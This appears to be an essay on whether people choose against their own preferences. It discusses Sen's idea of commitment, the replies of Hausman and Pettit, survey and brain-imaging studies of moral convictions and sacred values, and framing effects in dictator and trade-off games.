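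Asking the same people both questions probably exaggerated the disagreement somewhat, because seeing two similar questions side by side encourages people to answer them differently. The average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and 7.4 points among people who answered only one. But the share who would ever give up some happiness is likely to be higher than the share who do so in any single scenario. Some of the Denver patients chose between leaving a legacy and earning more, with the income set at three different levels. On average, 12 per cent chose against their predicted well-being at any one level, but 22 per cent of those whose answers changed consistently with the money did so at least once.

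All these choices were hypothetical, but the same group later studied a real one in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2014). They surveyed 561 medical students shortly after the students had submitted the official rankings of training posts that help determine where they train. The students also ranked the posts by how happy or satisfied they expected to be. The trade-offs between features such as prestige differed substantially between the two kinds of ranking. Life satisfaction came closer to the students' choices than feelings of happiness did, as it had among the Denver patients. This is some evidence that a person's overall judgement of her life reflects things she values apart from how she feels.

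In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to choose between small improvements, or small declines, in 126 aspects of well-being. One version of the study used more than a million choices by 3,358 people, and another used more than half a million by 896 people. In both, participants gave the most weight to family, money and health. In the larger sample, a one-point improvement in their children's health, on a scale of 0 to 100, counted 67 times as much as a point on the average aspect, while a point of life satisfaction counted about twice as much. Some participants may have wanted to appear to be good parents. The researchers estimated that the social desirability of an aspect explained about 15 per cent of the variation in these weights.

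The low figure for life satisfaction needs careful reading because participants had to hold every other aspect fixed in each question. A parent whose child recovers from an illness will normally become more satisfied with life. If the child's health has to stay the same, the extra satisfaction must come from somewhere else, so it is not surprising that people would give up less for it. The weights also depend on what people already have. In *Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021), 4,000 people in Britain and the United States chose between happy lives and physically healthy ones. Happier people were more likely to choose the happy lives, and healthier people the healthy ones.

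## Moral commitments: doing what one would rather not do

Many people in those surveys who gave up some happiness seem to have done so for a career, a higher income or their family, which they presumably wanted. But Ana might skip the lake because she promised to help carry boxes, even though she may not want to and may not care whether anyone thinks she is reliable.

In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) argued that his colleagues' theories left out this kind of motive because they gave each person a single ranking and used it for several purposes. He was arguing against Francis Edgeworth's "first principle of Economics", that every agent acts only from self-interest. His argument runs roughly as follows.

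1. Economists describe a person by one ranking of her options.
2. They use this ranking to describe what she chooses, to say what would make her better off, and to represent her view of what should be done.
3. One ranking can serve all three purposes only if choice, welfare and moral judgement always put the options in the same order.
4. They don't. People sometimes choose what they expect to leave them worse off because they think it right, and sometimes fail to do what they think right.
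5. So one ranking cannot serve all three purposes.

Step 3 is hard to deny, so the argument depends on step 4. On Saturday, Ana would be best off at the lake, next best in bed, and worst off carrying boxes. She thinks she should help, and sees no moral difference between the lake and bed. She chooses to help, but would otherwise have chosen the lake over bed. An economist who inferred her welfare from her choices would conclude that she is worse off if the colleague cancels, but she would be better off, because she would go to the lake. Sen wrote that a person with no use for distinctions like those between welfare, moral judgement and choice "must be a bit of a fool".

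The argument doesn't settle which of the three rankings should be called "preference", so by itself it doesn't show that Ana chooses against her preferences.

An obvious remedy is to give people more than one ranking. The economist John Harsanyi had already distinguished a person's ethical preferences from her subjective ones. According to the blog post *Amartya Sen’s commitments*, Sen thought this an advance, but the scheme gives no basis for choosing when the two rankings conflict. Sen proposed that people also rank the rankings themselves. Someone who prefers lamb to lentils may wish she preferred lentils, and the post argues that this wish can lead her to order the lentils. But she may still order the lamb, so a ranking of rankings doesn't determine a choice either. Such a ranking also fits some moral commitments poorly, because Ana can accept that she must help without wishing she liked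 lifting furniture.

### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguished two kinds of concern for others, sympathy and commitment. You feel sympathy if knowing that other people are being tortured makes you sick. Your concern is a commitment if the knowledge makes you feel no worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. Sen called action from sympathy egoistic "in an important sense", because sympathetic people are pleased by others' pleasure and pained by their pain, so helping others may also benefit the helper.

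Sympathy need not involve action. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, distinguishes contemplative from active sympathy. If a neighbour carries the wardrobe upstairs and Ana is glad for her colleague, her sympathy is contemplative and leads to no action. If she goes to help him and is glad when he is, her sympathy is active. Her aim might then be to spare him the trouble, with her own relief as a side effect, or it might be the relief itself. Several of Sen's commentators leave this open. Peacock argues that when Sen calls such action egoistic, Sen doesn't imply that the person is trying to get as much welfare for herself as she can.

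An observer also cannot identify commitment just by checking whether Ana ends up worse off. She might keep her promise and enjoy the afternoon more than she expected. Sen allowed for this by counting a choice as commitment even when it is also the best one for the person, provided that she would still have made it in some circumstances where it was not. Peacock concludes that commitment depends on her reason for choosing, whatever effect she expects on her own welfare. That makes commitment harder to observe, and Sen accepted that evidence for it must come partly from introspection and discussion, because records of choices are not enough.

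In his other example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second promptly takes the large one. The first complains that this was unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and the first says the small one, of course. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one.

Sen thought that if the first boy had been willing to take the small apple out of sympathy, he would have been happier for the other boy to have the large one, and so would have lost nothing when that happened. His angry complaint suggests that he wanted the large apple and would have passed it up only because he thought he ought to.

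But the first boy might be angry about the other boy's manners. Even a boy who hates large apples could object to someone who grabs the best one without hesitating. The philosopher Geoffrey Brennan doubted that the example shows what commitment is, and Peacock discusses an interpretation on which the first boy follows a norm that whoever chooses should leave the better apple, and is cross because the other boy broke it. This still gives him a motive other than sympathy, but it makes his anger weaker evidence that he would have preferred the large apple. Without that preference, the example isn't a case of choosing against one's preference.

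### What Sen's critics dispute

Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, divide Sen's critique into three steps. Sen argued first that commitments are an important part of human behaviour, second that rational choice theory, as most economists understand it, cannot accommodate them, and third that a different theory of rational action is needed. Hausman and the philosopher Philip Pettit accept the first step and reject the second.

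Hausman's reply follows from his view that preferences are total. If Ana helps, then unless she acted from weakness of will, she preferred helping, and the promise affected her choice by affecting her preference. He would rather distinguish among the many influences on preferences than contrast commitment with preference.

Much of this disagreement is about what "preference" means. Sen can say that Ana prefers the lake, and Hausman that she prefers to help, while they agree on every fact about her: she would enjoy the lake more, she believes she owes her colleague a Saturday, she helps because of that belief, and her choice is a bad guide to her welfare. Sen himself distinguished two senses of the word, a ranking of what a person chooses and a ranking of what she expects to benefit her. People choose against their preferences every day if the word means expected benefit, but they cannot if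 it means whatever ranking guides their choices.

How Ana decides to help is a further factual question. On Hausman's account, she weighs the promise together with the weather and her sore back, forms an overall ranking, and acts on it. But she might never form such a ranking, and instead remember that she promised, stop considering the lake, and look for her gloves. Or she might form a ranking that includes the promise and still favours the lake, and help anyway. She turns up at ten o'clock in all three cases, so watching her wouldn't show how she decided, although asking her what went through her mind might help.

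In 1985 Sen went further and argued that commitment can break the link between a person's choices and her own goals. Pettit objected that this is hard to understand, since a person who acts intentionally seems to need some goal of her own. If the goal is entirely someone else's, it is unclear why she is acting on it, and if she has adopted it, it is now hers.

Sen answered with the example of a passenger enjoying the view from a window seat. The man beside him asks him to lower the blind so he can see his computer game. The passenger thinks the game is silly and has no interest in whether the man plays it, but he lowers the blind.

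Pettit can say that the passenger has the goal of getting the blind down, which is plainly true, and Sen can say that he doesn't have the goal of helping the game along, which may also be true. If "goal" covers anything a person is intentionally doing, they hardly disagree. But if a goal is something to check progress against, the difference affects what the passenger would do next. If the game turned out not to work with the blind down, a passenger who wanted it to go well would look for another solution, while one who was merely being considerate could go back to his book.

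Pettit's own solution distinguishes "phenomenal" from "non-phenomenal" desires, roughly those a person feels from those she has only in the sense that something disposes her to act. Ana would then have a desire to help without feeling it. Hans Bernhard Schmid, who accepts all three steps of Sen's critique, argues instead that people can act on goals that belong to a group. A defender who stays back so that a teammate can score is pursuing the team's goal. This works well for teams, but a promise to a colleague need not give them a shared project, since Ana may regard the move as entirely his.

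### Asking people about the lake

Philosophers had mostly used invented cases to argue about counter-preferential choice. In *Decisions Against Preferences*, Messerli and Reuter ran two online experiments to see whether people report such choices. The example of Ana's Saturday is adapted from their study.

They asked participants to imagine themselves in her position, with friends suggesting the lake two hours before the move. Some read that the person moving was a colleague, and others that it was an acquaintance. Participants rated how valuable each option was from 0 to 10, "all things considered and independent of how you decide in the end", and then said what they would do.

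In the first experiment, 115 people completed the survey. About a third of them were in a control group, who rated and chose between a week at the beach and a week in a city. The second experiment had 98 participants and no control group, and it began by instructing participants to consider all the positive and negative aspects of an option before judging it overall. The table shows how many of the people who would help had rated the lake higher.

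| Experiment | Person moving | Helpers who had rated the lake higher |
|---|---|---|
| First | Acquaintance | 31.4% |
| First | Colleague | 31.3% |
| Second | Acquaintance | 36.6% |
| Second | Colleague | 26.3% |

These percentages leave out everyone who chose the lake, and with 40 or 50 people in each group, each percentage can hardly represent more than 18 people. In the first experiment, both groups who read about the move differed significantly from the control group, so careless use of the scale probably doesn't explain the result. The control group was an odd choice, though, because a beach holiday and a city break differ from the lake and the boxes in much more than the absence of a promise. The same Saturday with no promise would have been a closer comparison.

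Messerli and Reuter conclude that commitments can sometimes determine choices directly, as Sen thought, without first changing preferences. This follows only if the ratings already took the promise into account. Someone who rated the lake at 9 because of the swimming, and then remembered her colleague when asked to decide, didn't choose against a total preference, because her rating hadn't reported one.

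They had two answers to this objection. Their description of the lake option included telling the colleague that one couldn't come, so participants were told its main drawback. The second experiment, with its extra instructions, also produced similar results. If the first participants had overlooked the drawbacks, the figures should have fallen sharply.

Neither answer is conclusive. The description doesn't mention a broken promise, and telling someone that you can't come sounds like an apology for a scheduling conflict. Messerli and Reuter considered saying "break my promise" but thought the phrase too negative, and left it for a later study. The instructions in the second experiment used the example of a trip to Europe, with relaxation, good food and having something to tell one's friends as advantages, and jet lag, missing loved ones and missing an important meeting at work as drawbacks.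 Nearly all of these are advantages or drawbacks for the traveller, so participants may have learned to count everything the day would do for them and leave out what they owed others. Asking them to value the options independently of their decision could also have encouraged this.

People may also have wanted to look considerate. Someone who would in fact go swimming could rate the lake honestly and then say she would help, which would produce the pattern that Messerli and Reuter found. They point out that wanting to seem consistent would have the opposite effect, because people would match their ratings to their decisions. They also say they know of no reason why people's answers should systematically differ from their behaviour here, but wanting to look considerate is such a reason.

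The experiments are fairly good evidence that people say they would do things they rate as less valuable, in what they find a natural sense of the word. This is a problem for anyone who uses such ratings as a guide to choice. Hausman can accept the result, since a rating that omits the promise was never a total preference. But if he treated every mismatch as proof that the rating had left something out, no result could count against his view. A fairer test would explicitly ask people to include the promise in their rating and see whether they still ranked the lake higher. If a good number of them did and chose to help anyway, it would be hard to insist that they had forgotten something.

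### Reluctance and weakness of will

People also act against their rankings when they give in to temptation. Davidson, whose account of reasons came up earlier, gave the standard definition in "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970). Someone who does y acts with a weak will if and only if:

1. she does y intentionally;
2. she believes that she could do x instead; and
3. she judges that, all things considered, it would be better to do x than y.

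Messerli and Reuter illustrate weakness of will with Larry, who thinks it better to stay in his room and be faithful to his girlfriend, and then tries to seduce his flatmate. Davidson wanted to show that weakness has no essential connection with pleasure or with immorality. In one of his examples, someone comfortable in bed remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong and getting up will spoil his rest, so he judges that it would be better to stay where he is, but he gets up and brushes them anyway.

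The third condition separates these cases from ordinary reluctance. Here they are alongside two versions of Ana.

| Person | Would enjoy more | Judges better, all things considered | Does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larry | The seduction | Staying in his room | Tries to seduce her |
| The man in bed | Staying in bed | Staying in bed | Brushes his teeth |
| Ana keeping her promise | The lake | Helping | Helps |
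| Ana giving in | The lake | Helping | Goes to the lake |

If Ana helps, she acts against her inclination but follows her judgement, so she is not weak-willed by Davidson's definition. If she goes to the lake instead, she acts against her own judgement, as Larry and the man in bed do.

Messerli and Reuter, by contrast, think that a person who values the lake more and helps anyway does satisfy Davidson's definition, but that it would be odd to call her weak-willed. This is because she believes she has a good reason to keep her promise and that helping is the right thing to do. The man in bed has no such belief about his teeth, so he, unlike her, should find his own behaviour absurd.

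This explanation is a problem for their conclusion. If she thinks that helping is right and that the promise is a good enough reason to help, she has probably judged helping better, all things considered. Davidson's third condition then fails, which explains why she doesn't seem weak. But her considered judgement then agrees with what she did, much as Hausman expected. If she instead judges that the lake would be better even with the promise counted, she meets the definition, but it is less clear that she is being reasonable.

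Sen's side can avoid this dilemma by denying that an all-things-considered judgement is a preference. Ana could then judge that she should help, and reasonably act on that judgement, while still preferring the lake. This is a natural way to talk, but it rejects Hausman's definition of preference and so returns to the dispute about what the word means.

A few people may also judge that the lake would be better, even taking the promise into account, but help anyway out of determination. The philosopher Richard Holton would not call them weak either, because he thinks weakness of will is abandoning one's intentions too easily. On his account, Ana's will would be weak if she had firmly decided on Friday to help and dropped the plan when the sun came out. If she sticks to her decision, she shows the opposite tendency, which can also be a fault, for example if her colleague turns out to have hired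 professionals.

### Dispositions to act and rankings of outcomes

Some economists have tried to account for moral motives by adding another item to the utility function, next to income and leisure. Vanberg (2008), in *On the Economics of Moral Preferences*, argues that this overlooks the difference between preferences over outcomes and preferences over actions. He places moral preferences in the second group, as dispositions to follow certain rules of action. In his view, people acquire these dispositions because following such rules has generally served them well, and then follow the rules without working out the consequences each time.

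Suppose the colleague will finish moving at six if Ana helps and at nine if she goes to the lake. He has forgotten any promise she made, so he won't be hurt, and the pill will prevent any guilt. The promise therefore doesn't change the outcome of either option. Ana still helps if she has promised and goes to the lake if she hasn't, so a function of outcomes alone can't account for her choice.

No utility function defined only on what happens afterwards can represent both choices. The possible outcomes are the same in both situations, but the first choice requires the lake outcome to have a higher utility than the helping outcome, and the second requires it to have a lower one. Adding a term for the colleague's comfort wouldn't solve this, because his comfort doesn't depend on whether she promised.

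A function that also gives weight to the action itself avoids this difficulty. In Joseph Heath's model, as Messerli and Reuter describe it, an action's value is the value of its expected outcome plus a value for how appropriate the action is. In the table, breaking a promise subtracts 5.

| Option | Value of the outcome | Total without a promise | Total after a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | 7 | 7 | 7 |
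| The lake | 10 | 10 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

Ana now goes to the lake when she is free to and helps when she isn't. But a strong enough preference for the lake would outweigh the 5. If the lake were worth 13 to her, its total after a promise would be 8, and she would still go. Adding the numbers means assuming that people's moral commitments can be outweighed in this way, and whether they can is a separate question.

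There is evidence that people respond to more than what they and others will receive. In *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, Capraro, Halpern and Perc review experiments on games with monetary payoffs in which people's choices change with the words used to describe the actions, especially when the words raise moral concerns. A theory based only on the money has to treat the differently worded versions as the same choice. But this supports Vanberg less than it might seem to, because someone who chooses differently when an option has a nicer name may be easily led, whereas a person who has made a promise is supposed to keep it however the options are described.

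Economists can keep the outcome-only function by describing the outcomes more fully. They can replace "the lake" with "the lake, having broken a promise" and give that a 5. The function then fits Ana's choice, and the familiar mathematics still applies. As with the polite guest and the last piece of fruit, however, it isn't clear where to stop adding detail, and the function predicts nothing new until economists have said which facts matter to Ana. They could predict that she will go swimming if the colleague releases her from the promise, but they would be basing that prediction on her views about promises rather than on the function.

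The new descriptions also need to specify who breaks a promise, and sometimes when. Suppose Ana could get two neighbours to keep their own promises, but only by spending the morning nagging them and breaking her promise to help her colleague. If every broken promise has a value of −5, helping him totals −10 and nagging totals −5, so the function ranks breaking her promise higher. Most people who accept that they must keep their word don't think of this as a duty to minimise broken promises. To represent Ana correctly, the outcome has to be "a promise broken by Ana", with a separate number for promises broken by anyone else. Philosophers call such considerations agent-relative, and Peacock argues that commitment in Sen's sense is connected with them, although Sen never made the connection explicit. If Ana also wouldn't break this promise in order to keep two of her own next month, the description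 needs a date as well.

Measuring utility with lotteries becomes harder too. To measure the utility of "the lake, having broken a promise", she would have to consider a lottery that might lead her to break one. But a person who has promised to come may think it wrong to let a coin decide whether she does, and if she refuses the lottery for that reason, her refusal doesn't measure how bad she thinks the outcome would be.

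None of this counts against Hausman, because his total preferences can rank acts directly, including keeping a promise. Vanberg calls moral motives preferences, so he is objecting to the view that only outcomes matter, and someone could accept his distinction and side with either Hausman or Sen. Vanberg's distinction also fits some of Sen's examples better than others. A person who is ready to act to stop torture wants an outcome, the end of the torture, and would presumably be satisfied if someone else ended it first. But if Ana promised to come herself, she would still have to get out of bed even if someone else came in her place.

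## How moral convictions differ from preferences in experiments

Ana might long for the lake and care only moderately about promises, yet regard the promise as a moral matter and the lake as a matter of taste. So if moral attitudes differ in kind from preferences, the difference should show up even when the two are equally strong. The American psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues have tested this mostly with political issues, on which people often take the same side for different reasons.

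*Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, a 2025 study, gives the example of legalising marijuana. Some people support it because they enjoy the drug, which makes their attitude a preference. Others support it because most people around them now do, which makes it a convention. For others it is a moral conviction because they regard it as a matter of right and wrong.

Skitka's group asks each participant whether an issue is moral to them, rather than deciding in advance. Participants typically rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much their feelings about the issue are connected to their core moral beliefs. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, a review of this research by Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), warns against using importance or certainty as a substitute for this rating, since a person can be quite certain that she hates olives without seeing it as a moral matter.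 Many of the studies also measure how important, certain or extreme an attitude is, and adjust for this statistically.

The clearest effect sizes come from three studies by Scott Morgan and Skitka, covering 21 issues. Moral conviction correlated at 0.50 with believing that one's position was objectively true, and at 0.44 with believing that it applied everywhere. These correlations account for about 25 and 19 per cent of the variation, which is a lot for survey answers. Moral conviction still predicted both beliefs after the researchers adjusted for the strength of the attitude. But the questions overlap in meaning, because saying that a view rests on fundamental right and wrong already suggests that it applies everywhere.

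Reactions to authority are harder to explain by wording. In 2006 the US Supreme Court upheld the power of states to legalise physician-assisted suicide. How strongly people moralised the issue was a better predictor of whether they accepted the ruling than how legitimate they had considered the Court beforehand. In an experiment by Elizabeth Mullen and Janice Nadler, participants received a questionnaire and a pen, and were supposed to return both. Those who had read about a legal decision that went against their moral convictions were more likely to steal the pen.

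*Moral and religious convictions*, a 2018 study, calls this independence from authorities and peers the research programme's most robustly replicated effect. But according to *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a 2025 review, believing that others agree with a moral view makes people more inclined to think it objective. A person may therefore ignore a group of strangers who disagree with her and still be more certain because she thinks other people agree with her.

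People with strong moral convictions also keep their distance from those who disagree with them. They sit further away in the laboratory, and in surveys in the United States and China they preferred less contact. One study found no link between moral conviction and prejudice, but Skitka and colleagues object that it didn't account for whether participants agreed with the people they were judging.

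In three studies of campus disputes, Morgan found that a sense of obligation helped explain why people with stronger moral convictions were more willing to take part. Believing that protest would work and wanting to advance their group's interests did not help explain it. In a later study, anticipated pride and regret explained part of the link, so the sense of obligation involves some feeling.

However, moral conviction isn't quite the same as Ana's commitment. In one experiment, people read about a defendant who was either executed after a fair trial or killed by vigilantes. Those who were sure of his guilt thought his death equally fair in both cases. Other studies found that people tolerate lying and even violence that lead to an outcome they think is morally right. Ana's promise limits what she may do to get what she wants, but a high score for moral conviction doesn't identify people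 who accept such limits, and some high scorers seem rather quick to drop them.

### Values that people refuse to trade

Moral convictions and preferences may also differ in what people will give up for them. *The Interaction of Economic Rewards and Moral Convictions*, a 2015 study, cites evidence that people with strong moral convictions about Wal-Mart's business practices paid more for consumer goods. But people will also pay more for a shirt in their favourite colour, so a refusal to trade at any price would distinguish a conviction from a preference more clearly.

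Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied such refusals in "Protected Values" (1997). They defined a protected value as one that resists trade-offs with other values, especially money, and proposed that it comes from a rule about actions. If so, people should care about their own part in a wrong as well as the damage that results. They should also be fairly insensitive to quantity. Unlike someone who simply likes rare animals and would rather lose one species than ten, they may think it just as wrong to destroy one species as several. Baron and Spranca found that the values people refused to trade tended to have these features.

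In "The Psychology of the Unthinkable" (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that people can object to someone even considering certain trade-offs. Participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars either on a liver transplant for a young boy or on the hospital's other needs. Tetlock called this a taboo trade-off because it sets something sacred against money. Participants thought worse of the administrator if he deliberated for a long time, even when he then saved the boy. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, which Tetlock called a tragic trade-off, they thought better of him for taking his time. People don't normally think worse of someone for deliberating over a mere preference, such as which carpet to buy.

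Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, point out that researchers in this field have commonly relied on American college students who volunteer. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict*, instead studied Israelis and Palestinians. Participants read hypothetical peace deals in which their own side gave up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Some participants read a deal with only this concession. For others, the deal added a material benefit or had the other side also give up something it held sacred.

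Among people who held the issue sacred, the material benefit increased support for violent opposition to the deal, while the other side's symbolic sacrifice reduced it. If these people had merely wanted the land very much, even an inadequate sum of money should have made the deal slightly less bad. Participants could still have had total preferences about the deals if "selling the land" and "giving it up for peace" are treated as different options, but the results would still count against the idea that they were holding out for a high enough price for the land.

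The participants were responding to hypothetical deals, so the result may not apply to every negotiation. *What Sustains Wars*, a 2025 paper, repeats the warning that trying to buy off committed fighters could backfire, but accepts that struggles for power and resources may also involve much calculation of costs and benefits.

### Paying people to sign away their values

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) used real money to study the question. They recruited 43 people, 32 of whom did the first three steps below in a brain scanner.

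1. Participants read 124 statements one at a time. These ranged from "You are a Pepsi drinker" to "You are willing to kill an innocent human being".
2. They saw the same statements as 62 opposing pairs and chose one from each pair.
3. They said whether they would, hypothetically, accept money to give up each choice.
4. They could then sell their choices. For each one, they either named a price between $1 and $100 or refused to sell. If they named a price, they rolled dice for a number up to 100. When the roll beat their price, they were credited with that many dollars, and the opposite statement went into a document that they had to sign.

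On average, participants put 58.6 per cent of their answers up for sale. Berns and colleagues classed the answers a participant refused to sell as sacred to that person. They then examined the scans from step 1, taken before participants knew about the sale. Statements that a participant later refused to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, which earlier research had linked to moral judgement, and in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which it had linked to retrieving rules. Statements that a participant later put up for sale produced more activity in parts of the parietal cortex associated with weighing costs and benefits.

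Berns and colleagues concluded that people retrieve sacred values as rules and don't calculate their utility. They tested several other explanations, such as that the sacred statements were longer, concerned illegal acts or brought more associations to mind, and the main results held. The values people refused to sell were also stable. When 28 of the scanned participants repeated the choices 6 to 14 months later, they gave the same answer for 96.4 per cent of their sacred values. They said they had decided by right and wrong in 73.2 per cent of these cases, compared with 27.8 per cent for the answers they had been willing to sell.

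The offers were worth less than they appear because each participant's final payment was the average over all the items. Someone who asked $1 for an answer could expect a roll of about $50, but with 62 items this added only about 80 cents to her payment. A refusal might therefore mean only that she wouldn't sign a false statement for so little money. Berns and colleagues replied that few people had asked for prices near $100, so a higher limit would have made little difference. This is some evidence about how people would respond to a limit of $200, but very little about a limit of $1 million. Signing an answer also didn't commit participants to doing anything.

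Both brain regions are active in many other tasks, so the scans can't establish that someone is consulting a rule. Berns and colleagues singled out the temporoparietal junction partly from participants' later reports of how they had decided, so the scan evidence is not independent of self-report. They also found no difference in several areas linked to reward, but people who are only reading statements may have no reason to work out what anything is worth.

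A later experiment supports only part of this. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, a 2019 study, scanned 30 supporters of a group associated with Al Qaeda while they rated their willingness to fight and die for various values. The average rating was 6.61 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for the rest. Sacred values produced less activity in the parietal cortex, which fits the earlier result. But they also produced less in the inferior frontal gyrus, which overlaps with the ventrolateral area where Berns and colleagues had found more. The tasks were different, so this isn't a failed replication, but it leaves the evidence for rule retrieval thin. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, adds that the most direct brain studies of high-stakes commitment used people selected for their extremism.

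### How absolute are absolute values?

People who say that no benefit could justify an act may not have thought about it carefully. Baron and Sarah Leshner tested this in "How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?" (2000). When they asked participants to think of cases in which the benefits might be large enough, many withdrew the claim that the value was absolute. Many also accepted trade-offs when the harm was small or unlikely enough.

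The second finding matters because an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. If losing a species were infinitely bad, no finite benefit could make up for even a one-in-a-million chance of losing it. People who accept such a chance in return for cheaper electricity are therefore not treating the species as infinitely valuable.

They could still be following a rule, because a rule against doing something doesn't have to forbid every risk of doing it. Ana may think that nothing would justify deliberately breaking her promise, and still take a bus that might break down on the way. The counterexamples are more damaging, because a person who can think of a case in which she would make the trade has found an exception to a rule she had stated as absolute. But she may still refuse to break the rule for money. For example, she might agree to fell a forest to stop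 an epidemic but refuse any sum to fell it for a golf course.

### The same money under another name

In economic games, experimenters can hold the payoffs fixed and vary everything else. In the simplest, the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another, who has no say. Many people give something. Economists usually explain this by social preferences, meaning that a player cares about other people's payoffs, or about equality, as well as her own payoff. These preferences are outcome-based, since they depend only on who ends up with how much.

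In 2007 John List tested this with a small change to the game. Dictators started with $10 and recipients with $5. In one version, dictators could give up to $5, and about 70 per cent gave something, most often $2.50, which left both players with $7.50. In another version, they could also take $1 from the recipient. Only 20 per cent took the dollar, but the share who gave anything fell to about 35 per cent, and the most common choice was to give nothing.

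Outcome-based preferences can explain why a giver would become a taker, since she might like having $11 best, but not why she would switch to giving nothing, an option she had already passed up. The share of givers fell by about 35 percentage points, and takers can account for at most 20 of them. So roughly 15 people in 100 seem to have changed their minds between two options whose payoffs had stayed the same, like the polite guest whose choice of an apple depends on what else is in the basket.

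Nicholas Bardsley found something similar in 2008, and suggested that giving in these games might be partly an artefact of the experiment. A dictator who can only give may conclude that the experimenter expects her to. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber favoured a more moral explanation, which Capraro and colleagues describe in their review. They asked people how socially appropriate each choice was, and people rated keeping everything as much less inappropriate when taking was also possible. In both explanations, the dictator uses the list of options to work out how she ought to behave.

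In *Do the Right Thing*, Capraro and Rand (2018) changed only how they described the options. In their trade-off game, a player chooses between two payouts for herself and two others. Under the equal option, all three get 13 cents. Under the efficient option, which has the larger total, she gets 15 cents and the others get 23 and 13. Some players read that they could "be nice" by adding to the others' money. Other players read that they could be nice by giving up two cents to restore equality. In one study, the labels were "more generous" and "more fair" instead.

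| Study | Players | Chose equality when its label was favourable | Chose equality when the efficient option had the favourable label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: nice or not nice | 498 | 47.2% | 5.6% |
| 2: nice or not nice | 379 | 49.2% | 9.3% |
| 3: fair or generous | 263 | 55.3% | 22.9% |
| 6: nice or not nice | 275 | 48.2% | 13.9% |

A preference based only on the payoffs ranks the two options the same way under both labels, so it can't explain these differences. Beliefs about what the other players will do can't explain them either, because the other players make no choices. In a separate study, 76.8 per cent of people thought the equal option was morally right under the equality label, and 86.4 per cent thought the efficient option was morally right under the other label. Telling players that four out of five earlier players had chosen one of the options made much less difference than the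 label did.

One objection is that players were doing what the experimenter hinted they should. Capraro and Rand agree that they were hinting, and say they did so deliberately to learn how people respond to information about what is right. Their better evidence comes from a dictator game that the same people played without such labels. When the instructions had called the equal option nice, people who chose it gave away 40.1 per cent of their money in the dictator game, compared with 18.7 per cent for those who chose the efficient option. When the instructions had called the efficient option nice, those who chose it gave 30.0 per cent, compared with 17.2 per cent for those who chose the equal one. So generous people tended to choose whatever the instructions called nice, rather than consistently favouring equality or efficiency. We would expect this if they wanted to do the right thing, but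 also if some of them wanted to please the experimenter, since handing people money and asking how much they will share is a hint as well.

Tappin and Capraro (2018), in *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice*, tried to remove two other flaws in the original game. The efficient option paid the player two cents more, so choosing it could be selfish, and the nice option always required the player to act rather than leave things alone. In their refined version, people who chose the option with the moral label still gave more in the dictator game.

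### Adding morality to the utility function

Several models of these results work like Heath's model of Ana's promise. In the version by Capraro and Matjaž Perc, roughly,

utility of an act = value of the money it brings + weight × how right the person thinks it is

Suppose a player values each cent at 1, and the option labelled nice scores 1 for rightness while the other scores 0. If she gives rightness a weight of 5, equality is worth 13 + 5 = 18 when it has the label, against 15 for efficiency, so she chooses equality. When efficiency has the label, it is worth 15 + 5 = 20 against 13 for equality, so she chooses efficiency. A player with a weight of 1 chooses efficiency both times. The label starts to change choices at a weight of 2, so on this model about half the players in the table would give up at least two cents to do what the instructions called nice.

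Models differ mainly in where the moral score comes from. Krupka and Weber use what people think others approve of, while Capraro and Perc use what the person herself thinks is right. Capraro and colleagues illustrate the difference with a vegan who can buy a steak for $5 or a vegan meal for $10. She may believe that most people would approve of the steak and still buy the vegan meal. Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov calculate the score from payoffs by adding up how much each player misses out on. In the trade-off game, the equal option costs the three players 2, 10 and 0 cents compared with the efficient one, so the efficient option always scores as more appropriate. This model can't explain why so many people choose the equal option when it has the nicer name.

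Language-based games go further by attaching utility to descriptions. In an example by Adam Bjorndahl, Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, Bob wants to surprise Alice with a proposal, so proposing is worth 1 to him if she isn't expecting it and 0 if she is, although he does the same thing in both cases. The descriptions can also be coarse. If a shopper thinks in terms of "fifty-something dollars" and "sixty-something dollars", then $59.98 and $59.99 are the same to her, but $60 is different.

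This flexibility has benefits and drawbacks. The same approach covers doctors who judge a treatment differently when they hear survival rates instead of death rates, a difference unrelated to morality. Like adding ever more detail to the outcomes, it can also fit any choice after the fact. The moral explanation therefore depends on separately measuring which option people think is right, as Capraro and Rand did.

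In the models with a moral score, as in Heath's, enough money can outweigh doing right. These models don't easily explain why the Israelis and Palestinians who were offered money became more opposed to a deal, because a payment raises the deal's utility unless it also changes the moral score. The models may fit the trade-off game better. *Does observability amplify sensitivity to moral frames?* (2020) notes, citing work by Huang and colleagues, that labels have large effects at least when the payoffs are not too large. Most of the evidence comes from very small sums. *Gender differences in the equity-efficiency trade-off* (2019) pooled the choices of 5,056 people from 23 versions of the game, all of them Americans who were recruited through one online labour market and were deciding about cents.

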